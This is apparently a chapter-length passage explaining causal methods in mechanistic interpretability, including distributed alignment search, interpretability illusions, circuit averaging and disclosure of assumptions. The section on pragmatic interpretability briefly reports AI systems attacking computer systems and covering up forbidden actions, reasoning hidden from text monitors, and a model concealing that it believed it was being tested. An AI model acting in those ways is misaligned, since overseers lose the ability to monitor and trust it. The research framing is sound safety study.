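The alignments so far assigned whole units to S. A network may instead spread S over many units that also carry other variables. Suppose two units hold u₁ := S + 2z and u₂ := 2S − z, and the output is (3u₁ + u₂) / 5, which equals S + z. The base (1, 2, 3) gives (u₁, u₂) = (9, 3), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (21, 12).

| What is replaced | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
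|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| u₁ | 21 | 3 | 13.2 |
| u₂ | 9 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Both units | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| The component along (1, 2) | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Only the last patch changes S and leaves z alone. It treats the activations as a vector h and changes it along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h′ is the source activation, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

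The patch gives the component along v its source value and keeps everything perpendicular to v at its base value.

In a real network, researchers don't know the direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds the direction by training. The researcher chooses a site, an algorithm and a number of directions, and draws many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the algorithm gives the output that the patched network should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, but not the network, to make the patched outputs match these targets as closely as possible. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used for training.

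The search can only use directions that are perpendicular to one another. In Network B, patching along (1, 1) changes a + b from 3 to 9 by adding 3 to each unit. The output is then 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 for all three sources, so "set S to 9" is unambiguous, but 15 is still the wrong output. The rule that fixed Network B, which changed b and left a alone, is also linear, but its directions aren't perpendicular, so the search can't find it.

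### A benchmark for finding variables

*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares distributed alignment search with other methods on four tasks. The table gives the number of questions and the accuracy of two of the five models.

| Task | Questions | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 40,000 | 71% | 92% |
| Addition; subtraction | about 75,000 in total | 96%; 88% | 0%; 10% |
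| Multiple choice about an object's colour | 260 | 92% | 6% |
| School science, easy; hard | 5,000; 2,500 | 93%; 79% | 3%; 3% |

Mueller and colleagues hold that a model should generally do a task well before anyone analyses how, which rules out GPT-2 small for every task except the indirect-object task.

One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds features of an activation vector that play the role of a given variable in a given algorithm. A method scores well if interchange interventions on those features have the effects the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search did best. The features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained without a target variable, did no better than the network's own units.

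This comparison favours distributed alignment search in one respect, because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The private test set for the indirect-object task contains new names and objects, so memorising examples would not be enough to score well. But the result applies to researchers who already have an algorithm in mind, and it doesn't show which method is best for discovering one.

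The other part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It disables everything outside the circuit and measures faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that remains, with the fully disabled model as zero. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 in the disabled one and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out negative name movers might have a logit difference of 5, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. Under one of the benchmark's two measures, higher faithfulness is always better, while the other penalises any departure from 1. Both combine results for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The best methods estimated each component's contribution from gradients or trained a mask to select components.

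### A patch that works through an idle unit

A direction can pass the interchange test without carrying the variable on ordinary runs. Suppose that a network computes three activations from an input x and adds two of them:

h := (x, 2x, 0)

y := h₁ + h₃

The output y always equals x, and information about x reaches y through h₁. The second unit varies with x but has no effect on y. The third could affect y but is always 0. The table shows the results of inserting values from x = −1 into the run on x = 1.

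| What is replaced | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| h₂ | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ and h₃ | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| The component along (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

In the last row, the patch flips y to −1 without changing h₁. The component along (0, 1, 1) differs between the two inputs only because h₂ differs, but the patch divides the change equally between h₂ and h₃, and h₃ affects the output. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Replacing h₂ and h₃ completely, by contrast, does not change y.

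Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their example, h is (x, 0, x), where h₁ is the disconnected unit, h₂ is the dormant one, and h₃ carries the signal. The output y is 2h₂ + h₃, and the misleading direction is (1, 1, 0). Patching the activations for x = 1 along this direction, with the value from x = −1, gives (0, −1, 1), so y is again −1. Both examples need a factor of 2 because only half of the disconnected unit's change reaches the dormant one. In the example above, the disconnected unit varies twice as much as x, while in theirs the dormant unit has a weight of 2 in the output.

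They argue that such directions are common in perceptron layers. Each of these layers in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 activations and then reduces them to 768 numbers for the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect anything later. The activations may still vary with the input along many of those dimensions.

Their main experiment used the indirect-object task. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, aiming to make the model prefer the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the perceptron activations of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. For comparison, the experiment also used a second direction, found in the residual stream after the same layer.

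| What is replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All perceptron activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

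(A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers don't read it when they decide where to attend.)

The perceptron direction behaves like (0, 1, 1) in the small network. It has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part. Replacing the whole layer slightly *increases* the model's preference for the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

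The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects where the name movers attend is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Everything earlier layers contribute at that token position must pass through the residual stream, so information cannot bypass the patch there as it bypassed the perceptron.

They found similar illusions in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Patching one direction in a perceptron layer could make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, but replacing the whole layer had a negligible effect. They also showed that a common way of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

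### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They regard these cases as discoveries about how networks represent information, and they mainly argue that the check for disconnected parts would also reject good directions. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃ therefore has a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues patch along only the connected part, they get 1.8, which loses 80% of the effect.

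This figure depends on using the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line it defines, which means first rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, with no loss, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the misleading direction also gives 5 on this version of the check, because with only one output, the connected parts of all directions differ only in length. The small network is therefore a poor test of the check. The check can distinguish between directions in GPT-2 small's perceptron layer, which has 768 outputs.

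Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in the perceptron layer failed. It changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they get accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream, and an earlier study of the language model Alpaca reached around 85%. They add that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour hardly changes.

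Here, however, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that a single component carries nothing. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, and all of them scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. When searched together, those two scored less than 20%, while the attention block's whole output scored about 48%. A yes-or-no score misses components that each move the output only part of the way. Replacing the whole layer has the opposite effect, which is stronger evidence against the perceptron direction.

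Their objection to the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. The corresponding algorithm is just "give the source's answer", and a direction fitted to one pair would probably not work for other pairs.

The remaining disagreement is about which variables to use. In the network with h = (x, 2x, 0), let p be h₂ + h₃ and q be h₂ − h₃. The output can then be written as

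y = h₁ + (p − q)/2.

On every ordinary run p and q are equal, so they cancel. The misleading patch changes p from 2 to −2 and holds q at 2, which lowers y by 2. If q changes along with p, y stays the same. In this description, p is a direct cause of y by Geiger and colleagues' definition, but its influence does not show on ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between such descriptions is artificial for their small network. They add that in a real model, a description that made the misleading direction faithful would have to mix activations from different components.

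Both sides can therefore agree that setting p controls the output. As with Grant and colleagues' hidden pathways, this control doesn't show how the network normally distinguishes its inputs. The inputs x = 1 and x = −1 give different outputs because h₁ differs, and the outputs would still differ if h₂ and h₃ were deleted.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search considers only straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment can use any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, as far as interchange interventions can show, given five assumptions:

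1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right outputs when nobody intervenes.

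The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Suppose the algorithm for adding three numbers has the variable S. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated function can work out x and y from the activation and label it with the right S. After the researcher swaps in another value of S, the function can convert the result back into an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer, since the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The patched network then gives the right sum, but only because the function did the addition.

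Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to align an algorithm for the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. The alignments reached 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size, with random weights, although only the two largest models learn the task when trained. These models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the most complex alignment was nearly perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of linear alignments roughly followed the model's progress.

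In a smaller network that compared two pairs of objects, linear alignments worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network uses the variables. But non-linear alignments worked almost perfectly in all three layers.

Sutter and colleagues think it is reasonable to allow only linear alignments when there is independent evidence that a network represents the variable linearly, but they note growing evidence that networks represent some variables in other ways. Allowing only linear alignments would miss those variables, while allowing any function would find every variable everywhere. Even linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the alignment had learned part of the task. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a useful baseline. If the search succeeds there,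 its success in the trained network is little evidence of what training produced.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, given a suitable mapping from its states. A common reply is that the mapping must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances. Sutter and colleagues' result is troubling because their alignments meet a version of that condition by giving the right output after every interchange intervention.

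Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, still define implementation in terms of causal abstraction, but argue that implementation and representation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. This suggests judging an alignment by whether it works in cases that weren't used to construct it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such an alignment from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the alignments in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. An alignment they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. But their alignments generalised to new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, so a test set has to differ from the training set in relevant ways.

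Joshi and colleagues ask which hypotheses the available experiments could tell apart. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately without further assumptions. Likewise, in the network that adds three numbers, if y is 0 in every input, S always equals x, and no interchange intervention can show whether a site carries S or x.

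## Moving from individual runs to claims about a model

A patch on one run gives one number, but researchers usually publish an average over many prompts. That average can be zero even if the patched site matters on every run. Suppose a researcher patches four sites on the same four prompts and records how much each patch changes the logit difference.

| Site | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average effect | Average size |
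|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| D | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The last column uses absolute values. Sites A and B have the same average effect, although A matters on every prompt and B on none. Sites C and D have the same values in both of the last two columns, although D matters on only one prompt. Distinguishing all four sites requires looking at the individual results.

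Opposite signs sometimes come from the choice of readout. In the earlier example of a head that carries grammatical number, the readout was always the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are". The plural vector lowered this difference by 2 in singular sentences, and the singular vector raised it by 2 in plural ones, so the average effect over equal numbers of both is 0. If the researcher instead takes the logit of the verb that is right for the original sentence and subtracts the logit of the wrong one, every effect is −2.

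This remedy works only if the researcher knows what separates the two groups. Researchers who don't know could sort the prompts by the sign of the effect and look for what each group has in common. They would then have to test any pattern they found on new prompts, because sorting by sign guarantees that the two groups have different average effects on the original ones.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If three-quarters of them were like prompt 1 and a quarter like prompt 2, site A's average effect would be +0.5, even though the network had not changed.

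Each way of summarising the runs supports a different kind of causal claim.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The readout changes on one run | Token influence: on this run, the site's value influences the readout. |
| The leading answer changes on one run | Token causation: on this run, the site's having its own value rather than the inserted one caused that answer to lead. |
| The readout changes on most prompts in a sample | Type influence: in prompts of this kind, the site's value influences the readout. |
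| The average effect is well away from zero | Type influence, with a direction that holds on average but perhaps not on most prompts |
| The leading answer changes on a large share of prompts | Type causation: in prompts of this kind, values like the original ones cause that answer to lead. |

The last three rows also assume that the sample is typical of its kind. An average of zero rules out only the table's claim about the average.

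Averaging can also merge two mechanisms into one. According to Mueller, the circuit for numbered lists in Pythia-70M combines a mechanism that promotes the next item in any sequence with another that copies earlier parts of the same list. To avoid this problem, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups the prompts first and finds a circuit for each group. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit from a group of three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit worked only on two-operand problems. A single circuit for the pooled prompts would not have revealed that difference.

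### Do general claims rest on particular ones?

Researchers patch particular runs and infer general claims from them. Philosophers disagree about whether a general claim is only a summary of particular ones, as this practice may suggest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three positions.

Lewis and Daniel Hausman take type claims to be generalisations about token causation. On their view, "drowsy driving causes crashes" means that, in general, episodes of drowsy driving cause crashes. "In general" is weaker here than "usually". The claim can be true although most drowsy drivers get home safely, just as it is true that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus although most mosquitoes do not.

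Hume, Mill and Carl Hempel treated general causal claims as more basic than particular ones. For Hume, one type of thing causes another if the two constantly occur together, and a particular cause and effect are an instance of that regularity. On this view, Chris's smoking caused his cancer partly because smoking causes cancer. The story of the spilled ink counts against this view, and so does one that Patrick Suppes credits to Deborah Rosen, in which a golfer hits a ball into a tree and it rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, although hitting trees doesn't generally cause holes-in-one. A defender could reply that the case falls under a more detailed regularity about balls that strike a branch at that speed and angle.

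Ellery Eells thinks neither kind of claim is more fundamental. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has ever drunk one, so there are no particular deaths for the claim to generalise about. (Hausman has replied to this example.)

Each of these philosophers' views fits some aspect of a neural network. The network's weights and code are the same on every run, so they resemble the laws Hume's side would want, which cover even the oddest case. But those laws are the layers' arithmetic, and a claim such as "this head's singular vectors make 'is' come out ahead" is much less detailed and can have exceptions like the golfer's shot. Researchers support such a claim by counting runs, which fits Lewis and Hausman better. The counterpart of the plutonium is an activation that no input produces. The network's equations determine what would follow from it, and a researcher can check the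 answer by inserting the value.

As in the mosquito example, "This head makes the model choose the right verb" can sound equally true whether patching the head reverses the verb in 95% of prompts or in 5%, so a report should give the percentage.

### Three levels of question about a refusal

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the one below. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses harmful requests unless someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal.

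| Level | Question | What the answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| 2. Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the result holds for new jailbreaks. |
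| 3. Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal. | The same change works on other prompts. |

Let y be 1 if the model refuses, and let h be the activations at some layer. At the first level, the question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). At the second, it is whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), where "do" marks an intervention that sets h to h̃. The third level starts from a run that has already happened, with input x₀, activations h₀ and output y₀, and the question is which h̃ would have produced a refusal on x₀.

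A result at the second level can leave the third open. For example, a model might refuse 50 of 100 harmful prompts without a certain patch and 70 with it. At least two patterns would give those totals.

| Without the patch | With the patch | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | 50 | 35 |
| Complies | Refuses | 20 | 35 |
| Refuses | Complies | 0 | 15 |
| Complies | Complies | 30 | 15 |

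For each of the 50 prompts with which the model complied, the chance that the patch would have caused a refusal is 20 in 50 (40%) in the first pattern and 35 in 50 (70%) in the second. In the second pattern, the patch also removes 15 refusals that the model would otherwise have given. Doctors running a clinical trial often can't tell such patterns apart, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. But anyone who can run the network can test every prompt with and without the patch and fill in the table.

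### Rerunning a prompt and removing a concept

Aaron Mueller wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals in neural networks are "easy to obtain", because researchers control the whole computation and can read every activation. Yet Joshi and colleagues, who include Mueller, call claims about what a model would have done under an unobserved intervention "largely unverifiable". The two statements are easier to reconcile if they are about different questions.

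Anyone who has a model's weights and can rerun a prompt can test what the model would have output if a given vector had been at a given site, so calling this counterfactual "largely unverifiable" is too strong in their case. If the software samples tokens at random, the second run has to reuse the same random numbers, since otherwise a different draw could explain a different answer. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

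We can also ask what the model would have done if it had not recognised the request as harmful. This question is about a concept rather than a vector, so the researcher has to decide which activations represent the concept and which values count as its absence. As an invented example, suppose the model refuses when 2u + v − 2 is above zero, where u and v are activations. The activation u represents the recognition of harm, and v may as well. Both equal 1 on this prompt, while on harmless prompts u averages 0.6 and v averages 0.2.

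| Replacement | u | v | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +1.0 | Refuses |
| u set to zero | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | Complies |
| u set to its harmless average | 0.6 | 1 | +0.2 | Refuses |
| u and v set to their harmless averages | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Complies |

The result in every row is certain, and anyone can check it by rerunning the prompt. But the rows imply different answers to whether the model refused because it recognised the harm. More reruns of this prompt won't resolve the difference, because the answer depends on which rerun we treat as the case where the concept is absent.

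Joshi and colleagues' caution applies to this second question. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Hypotheses that a given set of experiments cannot tell apart form what they call an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class, so a researcher can know it without knowing which hypothesis is true. In the example, the effect of setting u to zero is identifiable, but the effect of the missing concept is not identifiable until other evidence shows what v carries.

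### Several circuits for one behaviour

"The circuit for this task" implies that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for an explanation leave only one standing. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation by brute force. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Even this function has more than one natural algorithm:

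(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two give the same output on all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. When A is 1 and B is 0, "A or B" and "A and not B" are both 1. When A is 0 and B is 1, "A or B" is still 1, but "A and not B" is 0.

Méloux and colleagues followed the two main strategies in the field. The first is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's output and then interpret its parts. Many circuits reproduced the "exclusive or" network perfectly, and each of them had several valid interpretations. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for units that pass every interchange intervention. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly in the same network, each at more than one location.

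Some of these explanations would be compatible if they served different purposes or described the network at different levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the purpose and the method of simplification in advance. However, "exclusive or" has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model can be tested on many more inputs, but it also has many more candidate explanations. The experiment shows that the standards do not guarantee a unique explanation, but it does not show how many they would allow in a large model.

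Redundancy alone can produce several circuits. Suppose the readout is y = min(1, a₁ + a₂) and both units are active. A program that deletes unnecessary parts can delete either unit, but not both. If it tries deleting unit 1 first, the circuit keeps unit 2, and vice versa. Both circuits give the right readout, and they differ only because the program tried the units in a different order.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, shows something similar in language models. The task was to copy a sequence. After "A B C D", some other text and then "A B C", the model should produce "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic method that removes the connections with the smallest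 measured effect one by one. They extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75.

The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger. These structural differences alone are not good evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens by different means, because connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, which suggests that the activations carry the same information in each. Extractions from a single band also differed from one another. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern in all five models.

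A test that finds no difference in function is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. The test detected the difference between the rules in six of these models, where removing components directly had already shown that the rules relied on different parts. In the main experiment, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The advantages mentioned earlier, which depended on the inserted value, were small. The experiment also did not test whether the models treat the bands differently at particular token positions or in features within a component.

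The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look better than it is. If a circuit contains a connection from one head to another, many studies keep all of the first head's outgoing connections during the test. Keeping only the connections in the circuit lowered the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

The small networks studied by Méloux and colleagues allowed different algorithms for the same behaviour, whereas the Pythia circuits were different lists of connections that appear to do the same thing. With the Pythia circuits, a researcher can still say what the model computes, but should describe the circuit as one that suffices. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the extraction several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results, which gives a more stable list.

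### Stating the assumptions

Any step from a patching result to a claim about a mechanism relies on assumptions, and researchers seldom list them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, give three for activation patching:

1. The components under study account for all the causal pathways.
2. The patch does not activate pathways that are normally dormant.
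3. The readout reflects the causal property of interest.

In the dispute over interpretability illusions, the direction that had its effect through an idle unit violated the second of these. Not every claim needs all three. For instance, a claim to have found the whole circuit needs the first, but a claim that one head influences the logit difference on one run does not.

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so to some extent. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded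 them, so they do not offer the counts as estimates for the field.

Two people then independently coded a further 30 papers, and again neither recorded a dedicated section. They saw only each paper's title, abstract, strand of research, venue and year, so their result doesn't show that the papers themselves lack such a section. The coders agreed on how much the papers disclosed only 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed on the type of claim in the abstract 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts are the wrong place to look for assumptions.

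Joshi and colleagues report a related survey of 186 claims in 50 papers. About half used language that could be read as claiming more than the method supported. For example, a paper might conclude from a patching result that a component "encodes" something or belongs to "the" circuit. The count depends on how one reads such wording, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

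Lin and Liu propose that a paper making a causal claim should say so in its abstract, name the strategy that identifies the cause, and list the assumptions. It should also test at least one core assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They borrow the practice from econometrics and note that it has not ended disputes about identification there.

The rule would make it easier to see which assumption is in dispute, but listing assumptions doesn't make them true, and a paper could comply by testing only the easiest one. The ten-paper audit is enough to motivate the rule because the argument for it doesn't depend on how common the omission is.

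### Judging interpretability by its uses

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by what people can do with it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems that matter for AI safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the method as working on proxy tasks, which researchers can try out on today's models as measurable stand-ins for a larger goal.

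Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is the need to investigate why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

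A tool can be useful for this purpose even if it doesn't identify a unique circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated such findings with other methods. In a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators did better with the tool than without it, and this improvement can be measured without knowing which components produced the activation.

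Joshi and colleagues reply that this standard relies on the assumption it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real task, and it carries over only if the method has found something both tasks share. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on data unlike their training data. A second internal explanation might fit the proxy equally well but fail on the real task.

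Joshi and colleagues are right that there must be a reason to expect success on a proxy to generalise, but the reason need not be a unique explanation. If every circuit in a set works on the new prompts, it doesn't matter for prediction which one a researcher has found. Joshi and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Classifying inputs into two groups requires only a description that keeps the groups separable by a straight boundary. Steering a model may require only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual variable.

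The practical position also raises causal questions. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decision. The second is a question about token causation on one run, and a benchmark average can't show whether a tool has answered it correctly.

### A worked report

A result should therefore be reported in enough detail for readers to see what it covers. Yao and colleagues patched a head in pythia-1b on sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", and their experiment can serve as an example.

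| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In sentences of this form, head 7 in layer 13 influences the choice between singular and plural verbs by carrying the subject's number. |
| Contrast | The head's own output rather than its output on a paired sentence whose subject has the other number |
| Held fixed | The sentence, the weights, everything in earlier layers and the rest of layer 13, while later layers recompute |
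| Readout | Log probability of the verb that fits the sentence minus that of the verb that fits its pair |
| Result | An average fall from +3.48 to −1.25, or 68% of the distance between the two sentences |
| Prompts covered | 192 pairs built on one template, with sixteen subject nouns |
| Would count against the claim | An equally large fall when the inserted output comes from a sentence whose subject has the same number, or little or no fall on new sentences of the same form |

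The first test in the last row is necessary because the measured fall shows that the head's output influences the verb, but not that *number* is responsible. Inserting any other sentence's output might disturb the model. If a same-number replacement lowered the gap by 0.5, about 4.2 of the 4.7 would depend on number. If it lowered the gap by the full 4.7, the head's output would still influence the verb, but the fall would no longer be evidence that number is responsible.

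Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found how much such a control can matter. The study added to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. It then tested whether the models used the same information when they later explained their choice. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the expert's supposed answer very well, and intervening along it had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. If the same were true of the head in pythia-1b, only about 1.1 to 1.8 of the 4.7 would be due to number.

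A failed control of this kind does not show that the head carries no information about number. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such a claim is "not established", since the information might be in a form the intervention did not reach. Testing new sentences can refute the general claim more directly. These should differ from the old ones in controlled ways, as Mueller recommends, for instance with new nouns first and then a new template. If the effect persists with the new nouns but not with the new template, this refutes a claim about English sentences in general but leaves the original claim intact. Testing new sentences is especially important if the researcher picked this head from the model's 128 because it had the largest effect on the old ones.

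In this report, the researcher does not claim that the head is the only route, or that its effect would be the same after a change elsewhere in the network. Supporting the second claim would require a joint test such as the four-point contrast. The report also omits how many of the 192 pairs changed their leading verb, which the researcher would need to know to make a claim of type causation. To make a claim about "The guard near the doctors" in particular, the researcher should give the readouts for that sentence with and without the patch.
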